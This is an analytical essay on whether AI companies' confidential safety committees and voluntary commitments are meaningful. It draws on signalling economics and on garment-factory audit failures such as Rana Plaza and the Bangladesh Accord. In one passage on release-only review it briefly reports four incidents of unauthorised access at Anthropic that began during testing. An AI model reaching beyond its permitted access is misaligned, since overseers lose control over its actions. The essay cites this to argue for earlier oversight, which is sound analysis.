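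A company can't expect qualified people to work long hours unpaid, but a member who depends on the fee has a reason not to disagree with the company. The rules for removing members probably matter more than pay. Schuett and colleagues recommend that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision, and that any removal should require a special majority and a special reason. Employees on an internal committee have less protection from reprisals.

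A company can bind itself by contract to follow an external board's decisions. The survey found in 2023 that only Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, could make binding decisions. A company may still break such a contract if it decides that releasing a model is worth facing a claim for breach. An internal committee is weaker still, because senior managers can dissolve it.

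Voluntary arrangements are usually weakest on consequences. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all three conditions for medical devices, and can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell. Rost judged frontier developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements compared. These are one analyst's ratings, but another analyst would be unlikely to rate voluntary commitments above the FDA. Without a regulator, consequences have to come from members of the governance body who publish their objections or resign, staff who threaten to leave, or customers.

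The six properties don't count equally. An advisory body whose members would resign publicly may restrain a company more than a body whose members have a veto but are afraid to use it, so strong consequences can partly make up for weak authority. But no other property can make up for a body never hearing about a case. A body could also have all six properties and still approve a dangerous model because the tests were poor. The list helps an outsider find where a company's practice departs from its policy, but it does little to show whether following the policy leads to safe outcomes.

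### A committee that has never said no

A record of unanimous approvals doesn't show whether a committee has real power. If a committee has approved all ten releases it reviewed, it may be a rubber stamp, or staff may be fixing problems before they submit a model because they know the committee would block a bad one.

A hypothetical example shows how little a short record of approvals reveals about whether a committee works. Suppose a working committee would find one submission in twenty bad enough to block, while a rubber-stamp committee would approve everything. The chance that the working committee would approve ten out of ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. An outsider who initially thought the committee equally likely to be either kind should, after ten approvals, put the chance that it works at about 37 per cent, which doesn't settle the question. Fifty approvals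 without a block would lower that chance to 7 per cent.

If the committee deters staff so well that only one submission in a hundred deserves blocking, the chance that it works is still about 38 per cent after fifty straight approvals. The better a committee deters staff, the more its record looks like a rubber stamp's, and an outsider can't correct for this without knowing how good the submissions were.

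A long list of vetoes would not show whether governance is real or symbolic. The committee might be strict, or staff might take it so lightly that they keep sending it bad work. A company could also let its committee block minor products while keeping the important ones away from it.

It would help more to know how many proposals staff changed, delayed or withdrew after taking them to the committee, and how much each change cost. If the committee acts as a deterrent, drafts and schedules should show these changes even if it never votes no. Schuett and colleagues report that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. An outsider could test this claim of influence without a veto by comparing the release plan before and after the review.

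### Advice that the company always takes

A perfect record of acceptance doesn't by itself show that an advisory body has influence. The company may have intended to do what the body recommended anyway, or the members may have learned to recommend only what management will accept. Acceptance is evidence of influence only when the company had wanted something else. One accepted recommendation that delayed a profitable product by two months is better evidence than ten that added a paragraph to a user guide.

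To judge such a record, an outsider would need to know what the company planned before it received the advice. A dated internal plan would show this, if someone trustworthy could see it. Otherwise, the outsider has to wait for a disagreement in which following the advice would be expensive for the company. Axon's board faced that test over the company's drone plan, which Axon announced without consulting the board.

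### A powerful body that meets too late

A committee may have an undisputed veto over public release but first hear about a model a week before launch. By then the company has paid for the training, promised the model to customers and perhaps announced a date. The committee can still say no, but its members know how much disruption that would cause, and they have had only a week to become certain enough to justify it. With the same veto, the committee would have more influence if it were involved at the planning stage, when plans are easier to change.

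For some risks, a veto on release comes after the harm. Anthropic's four incidents of unauthorised access, for example, began during testing. A body that reviewed only public releases would have had no occasion to consider those tests beforehand. To cover such cases, a company would have to require a review before it gives a new model access to tools or networks, even internally. The charter of a release-only body could grant it strong powers, and an outsider would notice this gap only by reading the mandate.

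### Can a symbolic body become a real one?

Someone who helped set up a weak committee could reasonably argue that strong committees often start out weak. Once a company announces a committee, employees and outsiders can hold the company to its word, and members may come to expect real work. The company may eventually find it easier to make the committee function than to keep explaining why it doesn't.

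There is some evidence for this. Bromley and colleagues cite research on auditing in which employees absorbed the values behind audits and routinely met the auditors' demands. The same research found that this could fail to improve performance, so a policy that employees follow may still not achieve its purpose. Schuett and colleagues write that Google's old motto, "don't be evil", reportedly had a significant influence on its culture, and that employees can protest or threaten to leave when a company violates its published principles. In an experiment in Bangladesh, garment factories' safety committees became more active once foreign buyers enforced the rules governing them.

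The evidence from the pay plans suggests the opposite. Westphal and Zajac found that every company that made grants under its plan during their study period had made them at the start. The other 102 plans were still unused when the period ended.

Outsiders can also lower their standards and accept symbolic governance as sufficient. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that employers' own grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies came to shape how American judges understood compliance with discrimination law. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) described the result as a "symbolic civil rights society". Similarly, a court or regulator could come to treat the existence of an independent safety committee as proof that an AI company had taken reasonable care.

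A safety committee probably has a better chance of becoming real than a pay plan did. Nobody's job was to make an unused pay plan work, and the executives it would have put at risk had good reason to leave it unused. A committee has members, and the company may have staff who joined because they cared about safety. But appointing someone is not enough. Westphal and Zajac describe an affirmative action officer at a small American college who issued policies that met the legal requirements but preserved discretion over actual hiring and promotion. Members and staff can push for more only if they know what the company promised and can see that it is falling short. A company that hides a committee's mandate and decisions from its employees as well as the public prevents the people most likely to make the committee real from doing so.

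## When is a signal costly enough to be believed?

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to make if false as if true. A company's announcement that its safety committee works is cheap talk, because a company with a useless committee could announce the same thing. Economists' work on cheap talk, costly actions and silence is useful for judging confidential safety bodies because outsiders can apply it without access to the body. They only have to ask which kind of company would have behaved as this one did.

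### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk can still be worth hearing. Two friends arranging to meet have no reason to lie about the place, so each believes the other without a guarantee. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the extremes: if the speaker and the listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything, and if one's gain is exactly the other's loss, the listener learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved the cases in between. A speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

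Suppose a new model's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the number. Outsiders want their level of caution to match the risk. The company also wants some caution, since an accident would hurt it too, but it wants 10 points less than outsiders do. It can't credibly report the exact figure, because if outsiders believed exact figures, the company would report 10 points too low, and outsiders would soon stop believing them.

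The company can, however, credibly report whether the risk is above or below 70. Outsiders who hear "below 70" will choose a caution of 35, the middle of that range, and outsiders who hear "above 70" will choose 85. A company whose risk is exactly 70 would like a caution of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no preference between them. At any lower risk it prefers 35 and at any higher risk it prefers 85, so it tells the truth even though nobody would punish a lie. If the company wanted 25 points less caution than outsiders, even this crude report would not be credible.

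When an AI company warns officials that hackers are trying to steal its models, the officials have some reason to believe it, because both sides want to stop the theft. But a company's statement that its safety committee is effective shouldn't change anyone's mind, because every company would like outsiders to think so, whether or not it's true. An admission that management had overruled the committee would be more believable, since few companies would gain from a false admission.

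### The separation condition

An action may convince people when a statement would not. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers could learn from an applicant's education, even if studying did nothing to make the applicant better at the job. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers pay each worker what they believe that worker produces. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's pay by 1, so the more productive workers will study if y/2 is less than 1, and the less productive ones won't if y is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly.

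The same reasoning applies to companies. Let B be what a company gains when outsiders believe that it is careful, whether in sales, investment or freedom from regulation. An action separates careful companies from careless ones if:

cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company

A costly signal is an action that meets this condition. Suppose B is 100, in arbitrary units. Announcing a safety board with secret members and secret decisions costs either kind of company 1, for a press release. Each kind gains 99 by announcing a board, so both do.

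Now suppose a company can bind itself to hold a model back for eight weeks whenever the model fails an outside safety test. Each hold would cost either company 200 in lost business. The careful company expects to fail one test in five, so the rule would cost it 40 on average. The careless company expects to fail three in four, so the rule would cost it 150. Accepting the rule would leave the careful company 60 ahead and the careless one 50 behind, so only the careful company accepts.

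Delay is expensive for AI companies. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Dean W. Ball argues that a new model has only a few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink, and that every week of delay shortens that period.

The table compares the hold with other things a company might do. It assumes that a hold costs 25 a week.

| Action | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who does it if B = 100? |
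|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a secret board | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Endow a safety institute | 90 | 90 | Both |
| Endow a larger safety institute | 120 | 120 | Neither |
| Accept a two-week hold after a failed test | 10 | 37.5 | Both |
| Accept an eight-week hold after a failed test | 40 | 150 | Only the careful company |
| Accept a 24-week hold after a failed test | 120 | 450 | Neither |

The smaller institute costs the careful company more than twice as much as the eight-week hold, but outsiders learn nothing from it because a careless company would pay for one too. The total cost matters much less than the difference in cost between the two kinds of company. With these numbers, any hold of six to nineteen weeks would let outsiders tell them apart. Within that range, a longer hold costs the careful company more and gives outsiders no extra information.

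The example depends heavily on the hold being binding and the tester coming from outside the company. If a careless company could ignore the hold and suffer only bad press, at a cost of 30, it would accept the rule and break it after every failed test, at an average cost of 22.5. It would also accept the rule if it could choose a lenient tester who failed only three in ten of its models, because the average cost would then be 60. This is one reason to care about who picks and pays the tester.

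### How far should a signal change an outsider's mind?

In practice, some careful companies would refuse the hold because their investors object, and some careless ones would accept it because they overrate their own models. An outsider therefore has to estimate how much more often careful companies accept the hold than careless ones do.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is careful. If 90 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones announce a secret board, an announcement raises that chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones accept the hold, an acceptance raises it from 50 per cent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent.

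| Action | Careful companies that take it | Careless companies that take it | Belief if the company takes it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a secret board | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Accept a binding eight-week hold | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Almost every company has a board to announce, so an outsider learns more from a missing board than from an announced one. This gives companies a reason to set up a board even if they expect no credit for it.

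The outsider's initial belief also matters. Someone who first thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the company was careful would move to 11 per cent after the board and to 40 per cent after the hold. A suspicious outsider could therefore accept the hold as strong evidence and still think the company was probably careless.

About fifteen announcements like the first would be needed to match the evidence from one hold, and only if they were independent. Announcements by the same company are not independent, because a careless company that found it easy to announce a board will find it just as easy to announce a council, a charter and a set of principles.

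### Why silence should be damning

Outsiders are usually told nothing, and there is a strong argument for assuming the worst when that happens. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes may each contain anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie on the label, and buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

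A seller with 100 apples in a box will write "100" on it. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label the box too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until buyers can assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. A vague label doesn't help the seller, because buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "seven".

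Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal facts but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. This selective disclosure gives a false overall picture even though each statement is true. A sensible buyer corrects for it by assuming that no unreported fact is better than the worst reported one. Someone reading a company's list of five safety tests that a model passed could likewise assume that no unlisted test had a better result than the least impressive one listed.

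By this argument, a company whose committee had changed ten releases last year would publish the number, a company with nine would follow, and so on until only companies with no changes to report stayed silent. None of the six companies compared earlier regularly publishes such a record, so outsiders would have to assume that none of their committees had changed a release.

### Why silence is often ambiguous

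That conclusion would be too quick, because unravelling needs conditions that often fail.

Disclosure may be expensive. Suppose that companies have safety scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and that publishing a score costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because competitors learn something from it. Companies scoring below 20 will then keep quiet. Outsiders will assume that a silent company has that group's average score of 10, which is also what a company scoring 20 would have left after paying the cost of publishing. If publishing cost 30 points, every company below 60 would keep quiet, including some decent ones. An AI company with real trade secrets or security risks in its committee's papers could be in that position. But outsiders can't see how much disclosure would cost, and a company can claim that the cost is high whether or not it is.

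Outsiders may also not know whether a company has anything to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with nothing to disclose. Suppose that half of all companies have never measured their safety and have no score to publish. With the same scores as before and free disclosure, companies that scored below about 41 can stay silent, and outsiders will treat every silent company as if it had scored 41. That figure would drop to 24 if only one company in ten had no score, and to zero if every company had a score.

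If a company hides its committee's mandate, its silence about a new model could mean that the committee objected, that it approved, or that nobody asked it. If the company publishes a rule that the committee reviews every model before release, outsiders know that a verdict exists, and silence about it looks worse. A company can publish such a rule without exposing secrets, so refusing to do so is harder to excuse.

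Some claims are too vague to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient cannot verify that, but can look up the doctor's medical school. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats checkable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a scale. Most statements about safety bodies fall between them.

Outsiders sometimes cannot check even a precise technical claim. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in a model's safeguards, but that the British government institute that found the weakness could not properly test the final version.

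Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't check is a warranty. A buyer can't tell how well a factory built a car but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller offers to pay if it does. The eight-week hold works similarly, because outsiders can't observe how careful a company is, but they can observe a failed test and a late release.

A company could also commit itself to silence in advance. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes a game between an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak.

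If a strong defender can prove its strength, an attacker who sees no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points out that a prior commitment to reveal nothing would avoid this, because silence would then carry no information. Similarly, a company that adopted a rule never to publish its committee's verdicts, before it knew any of them, could fairly ask outsiders not to treat a particular silence as bad news. It could no longer ask this once it had publicised a favourable verdict. Outsiders could still wonder why it wanted the rule.

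Finally, the best organizations may keep quiet because they have nothing to prove. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, mid-ranked schools were the most likely, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. This explanation probably applies to few AI safety committees, because people can judge a famous business school by its graduates but have little other evidence of how well a secret committee works.

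### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have studied costly signals mainly between states, where governments may have strong reasons to bluff. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one central idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will face only if they break their word, such as public anger at home. They sink costs when they take on an upfront expense that they can't recover, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the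 model's reason for ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI, and the table includes some of its examples.

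| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

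An action in any of these rows separates careful companies from careless ones only if it meets the separation condition. Secrecy affects each kind of action differently.

Tying hands looks the most promising, because a company that intends to keep its promise expects no penalty. A careless company that plans to break the promise discounts the penalty by the chance of being caught. If its gain, B, is 100 and the penalty is 500, the promise deters it only if that chance is above 20 per cent. A promise to obey a committee whose decisions are secret is therefore close to cheap talk, however severe the penalty, because outsiders would rarely learn of a breach.

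Sunk costs are weaker evidence than they look. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that an aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, since it has more to gain from lulling its rivals. Similarly, a careless company may gain more than a careful one from a reputation for care, because it can use that trust to skip work it would otherwise have to do. If being believed were worth 160 to the careless company, it would accept even the eight-week hold, at a cost of 150.

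Instalment costs share this problem, and the company may also stop paying them. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. Quek points out that some commitments to pay in future need a hand-tying mechanism to support them. For an AI company, a five-year contract with an outside tester, with a heavy fee for cancelling, would be better evidence than a testing budget that managers renew each year.

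A government that builds bomb shelters to back a threat to fight pays a reducible cost, since it recovers some of the shelters' value if it carries out the threat. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to promises of restraint with an escrow, in which a neutral party holds assets and returns them only if the depositor keeps its word. Suppose an AI company deposited 150 on the promise that it would follow its own release policy. A careful company that saw a 5 per cent chance of losing the deposit would expect to lose 7.5, plus interest. A careless company that saw an 80 per cent chance would expect to lose 120, plus interest, and would decline. The neutral party would need to see enough of the company's decisions to judge whether it had kept the promise, but those decisions could stay confidential from the public.

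Many actions combine several kinds of costly signal. If a company builds a testing laboratory and publicly promises to use it for every model, the construction cost is a sunk cost, the running costs are instalments, and the promise ties the company's hands.

### Do people respond to costs as the theory predicts?

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened to go to war with another over territory, and that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

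| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs made a low-cost signal more believable to participants than a free one. Even high instalment costs did not raise belief significantly above the level for a free signal. A company that makes a small sacrifice for safety may therefore get no credit for it, perhaps because people notice that it could have made a larger one.

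The experiments tested threats made by invented countries, and people may judge a company's reassurances differently. The wording also seems to have mattered a good deal, since average ratings for free signals ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the different kinds, though none of them cost the sender anything. The experiments measured what people believe rather than what they ought to believe. More than half of those who read about a free threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible.

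### Can a company buy or fake a costly signal?

Wealth undermines any signal with a fixed price, since a donation that costs a start-up a year's revenue may cost a large company less than an advertising campaign. Wealth matters much less when the price is lost sales. An eight-week hold on a model costs a larger company more, because it has more customers waiting, unless it has an equally good model to sell them in the meantime. Patell and Guest add that sums that look large today could look trivial if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth. A penalty set as a share of revenue would hold up better than one set in dollars.

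Outsiders can also misjudge what a signal costs. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. Suppose a company accepts the eight-week hold when a chip shortage would have delayed its models anyway. It gives up almost nothing. If half of careless companies accepted for this reason, rather than the 10 per cent outsiders assumed, outsiders should be only about 55 per cent confident in a company that accepts, but they would still be 86 per cent confident. Outsiders can also miss a real cost. If a company privately drops a profitable feature on its committee's advice, they can't give it credit because they don't know about the sacrifice.

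A company may have another reason to bear the cost. Spence noted that people may study because they enjoy it or want the status, and that these benefits should be counted alongside the higher wage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes the equivalent point with a model of an AI provider and the businesses that buy access to its system. Those businesses bear costs when the system is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Some safety spending therefore pays for itself, and even a company that cared only about profit would do it. Such spending may still make the product safer, but it is poor evidence of what the company will do when safety and profit conflict, which is when a safety committee matters most.

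Spence also observed that a signal's cost can depend on one kind of ability but not another. A company that accepts holds after failed cybersecurity tests may be careful about cybersecurity but careless about how its own staff use unreleased models. Outsiders should infer only the kind of care that makes the signal less costly.

A signal that was reliable when a company sent it can become outdated. The standard theory assumes that the sender's character stays fixed, but governments get new leaders, and existing leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. Companies can change just as abruptly, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. If a company has to renew a costly commitment with every release, outsiders get new evidence each time, including about whoever is then in charge.

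## Did voluntary codes make supplier factories safer?

Clothing and electronics brands have made voluntary safety promises since the 1990s, mostly about factories they don't own. Auditors have visited thousands of these factories, so researchers can measure what the promises achieved, which nobody can yet do for AI companies.

A brand writes a code of conduct for its suppliers, setting standards on matters such as working hours, child labour and fire exits. An auditor from the brand or a separate auditing company then visits the factory, checks the premises and records, talks to managers and workers, and fills in a checklist. The report goes to whoever commissioned it and perhaps to other buyers, but usually not to the workers or the public. The brand decides whether to demand repairs, cut its orders or do nothing.

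Many brands do little at that last stage. They enforce price, delivery date and quality by contract but treat codes and audits as outside the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. Audit reports may also leave out the worst problems. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails.

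### What auditors find and what they write down

Nike put a good deal of money and staff into its monitoring programme, which was among the largest. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used audits of more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries, from 1998 to 2005, to see whether conditions improved. Monitoring alone seemed to achieve little, but conditions improved considerably where suppliers also got help with the causes of the problems, such as poor scheduling. A factory that plans its work badly will need overtime to meet its deadlines, however often an auditor objects. The study was not randomised, so the suppliers that got help may also have been the ones most willing to change.

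Research of this kind relies on auditors to record the violations that exist. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined how fully they do so, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The data came from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which insisted on anonymity. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

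| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About 1 more |
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Unannounced visit instead of announced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |
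| Factory's fourth audit instead of its first | 2.8 fewer |

Most of these effects are small, but the first five shouldn't exist if auditors simply recorded the conditions they saw. The last is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because the number of violations would fall whether factories had fixed the problems that earlier auditors found or managers had learned what auditors look for.

### Ali Enterprises

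Ali Enterprises made jeans in Karachi for the German discount chain KiK, among others. On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. On 11 September a fire killed nearly 300 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits, as Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*. According to Short and colleagues, locked emergency exits and barred windows clearly violated the standard, so the certificate covered this danger.

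Social Accountability International (SAI) owned the standard behind that certificate. A related body, SAAS, accredited the companies that issued certificates, and SAI's *Q & A* confirms that RINA issued this one. But according to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour rights groups, RINA never visited the factory and subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, which had no accreditation from SAAS. RI&CA carried out the audits in June and July and, by this account, was the only one of the four organisations that had been inside the factory.

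RINA replied that the factory had met the standard when audited and that conditions had changed before the fire about two months later. One worker's account partly supports this. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If so, an auditor could have accurately described what they saw and still been wrong about the factory's safety on other days. KiK wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had also audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left. The last of these audits was in December 2011.

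Buyers could see that the factory held a certificate, and KiK cited the certificate as a reason for its confidence. The report behind it was not public, so workers who knew which doors stayed locked could not contradict the report. After the fire, a campaigner quoted in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* accused SAI of hiding behind a "veil of secrecy".

### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, housed five garment factories. Cracks appeared in the building on 23 April 2013. Managers sent workers back in the next day, and it collapsed, killing 1,134 people.

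Auditors had checked two of the five factories against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of brands and retailers, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *BSCI 10th Anniversary Shame over Rana Plaza* (2013). The German company TÜV Rheinland audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012. The audit covered one floor and was a social audit, which mainly examines how an employer treats its workers.

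Survivors and campaign groups complained to the German government office that hears disputes under international guidelines for multinational companies. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the office rejected the claim of joint responsibility because the audit had not included the building's supporting structure. That may well be correct, but the complainants had two good replies. They said the auditors had missed problems that a social audit is supposed to find, including child labour, as Human Rights Watch (2018) recounts. They also said the audit report described the building's construction quality as good. In *More for show than safety*, ECCHR asks why the report mentioned construction at all if nobody had asked the auditors to assess it.

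A BSCI member had commissioned the audit, and neither the report nor the contract was public. According to TriplePundit, campaigners had to ask BSCI to disclose both. Without the contract, neither the workers on that floor nor outsiders who knew that Phantom Apparel had been audited could find out that the audit did not cover the building's structure.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

The collapse led to two large safety programmes. Brands, most of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement with trade unions. (The Bangladesh Accord is unrelated to the White House accord on AI.) According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and 220 brands had joined by July 2015.

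The Bangladesh Accord differed from ordinary codes in almost every respect in which they had failed. Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)* lists independent inspections, online publication of safety violations, a promise by retailers to underwrite repairs, and legally binding arbitration. Under the text reproduced in Bangladesh Accord's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2018), unions and companies each had up to three seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The committee chose the safety inspector, set the inspector's pay and reviewed the inspector's work, so no single brand or factory could replace an inspector it disliked.

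In 2016 the two global union federations used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands, which they accused of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. Their names remained confidential, but outsiders could still tell from the settlements that the promise was enforceable.

Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration, according to Boudreau (2024) in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. They set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with 29 member companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target. It covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers. Any factory that failed to comply lost the business of every member, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way before it closed at the end of 2018. The Alliance could therefore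 penalise suppliers, but unions were not parties to the agreement, so they could not take a member to arbitration for breaking its promises.

It is difficult to say which programme did more for safety. The Accord reported that, by the spring of 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in its first inspections. The Alliance reported that, by the end of that year, factories had completed 93 per cent of its required repairs. The higher figure doesn't show that the Alliance did better, because each programme counted its own repairs, and a programme can raise its average by suspending slow factories and leaving them out of the count. There was also no untouched group of factories for comparison, since the two programmes covered 60 to 70 per cent of the sector and the government and the ILO were working on the rest.

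The evidence on money is weaker still. Short and colleagues describe the Bangladesh Accord as a commitment to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on factory improvements, but a commitment doesn't show how much the brands and factory owners each eventually paid. Changes in garment wages also can't be attributed to either programme, because the government raised the industry's minimum wage in 2013.

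The Accord's inspections did not cover boilers, so brands relied on ordinary social audits for those. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory called Multifabs and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers had inspected the factory repeatedly, and outsiders could still use their findings to check another auditor's work. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* compares those findings with a TÜV Rheinland audit report on Multifabs.

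### An experiment with paper committees

After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh also required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee had to meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, and recommend improvements. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government did little to enforce the law, and many factories had a committee in name only.

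Boudreau worked with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018 to test whether outside enforcement could change that, in an experiment covering 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance had checked beforehand that each factory had formed its committee legally. When the research team visited, all but one of the factories had a committee, at least on paper. One committee in ten had never met, and only 15 per cent had ever carried out a risk assessment, partly because some were only a few months old. One committee consisted entirely of managers. On a later visit the factory named some workers as members, but the researchers learned from interviewing them that managers had told them to take part.

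Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories for enforcement and left the other 43 under ordinary monitoring until the study ended. At each chosen factory, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from the committee for two days, and the committee drew up a schedule of the activities the law required. For six months, the factory had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity. Alliance staff followed up with calls, emails and visits, and a factory that repeatedly sent nothing moved closer to suspension.

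The next table compares the two groups about five months after the first visit.

| Measure | Ordinary monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Committees that had carried out a risk assessment | 15% | 56% |
| Meetings per three months | 1.3 | About 2 |
| Workers visiting the factory clinic each day | 1.1% | About 0.9% |
| Workers with an officially recorded injury each month | 0.2% | About 0.25%, which could be chance |

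Factories under enforcement also did slightly better on a safety checklist that researchers completed on site. For example, workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. The clinic figures come from only 62 factories, so they are suggestive at best. Recorded injuries probably rose because people reported more of them, since the increase was in minor injuries and workers under enforcement were also more willing to tell the researchers about accidents. An AI company might likewise disclose more incidents once its safety body becomes effective.

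Boudreau found no clear evidence that the gains came at the workers' expense. Under enforcement, average wages were 1 to 2 per cent lower and employment was about 1 per cent lower, but chance could easily produce differences of that size. Productivity did not fall.

Enforcement worked mainly in factories that were already well managed, as measured by how often managers held production meetings with workers. Compliance with the committee law rose more than four times as much in these factories as in badly managed ones, where it barely changed and workers became less satisfied with their jobs, at least for a time. Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the committees were still more compliant than those in the comparison group, but the safety gain had shrunk by about half, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

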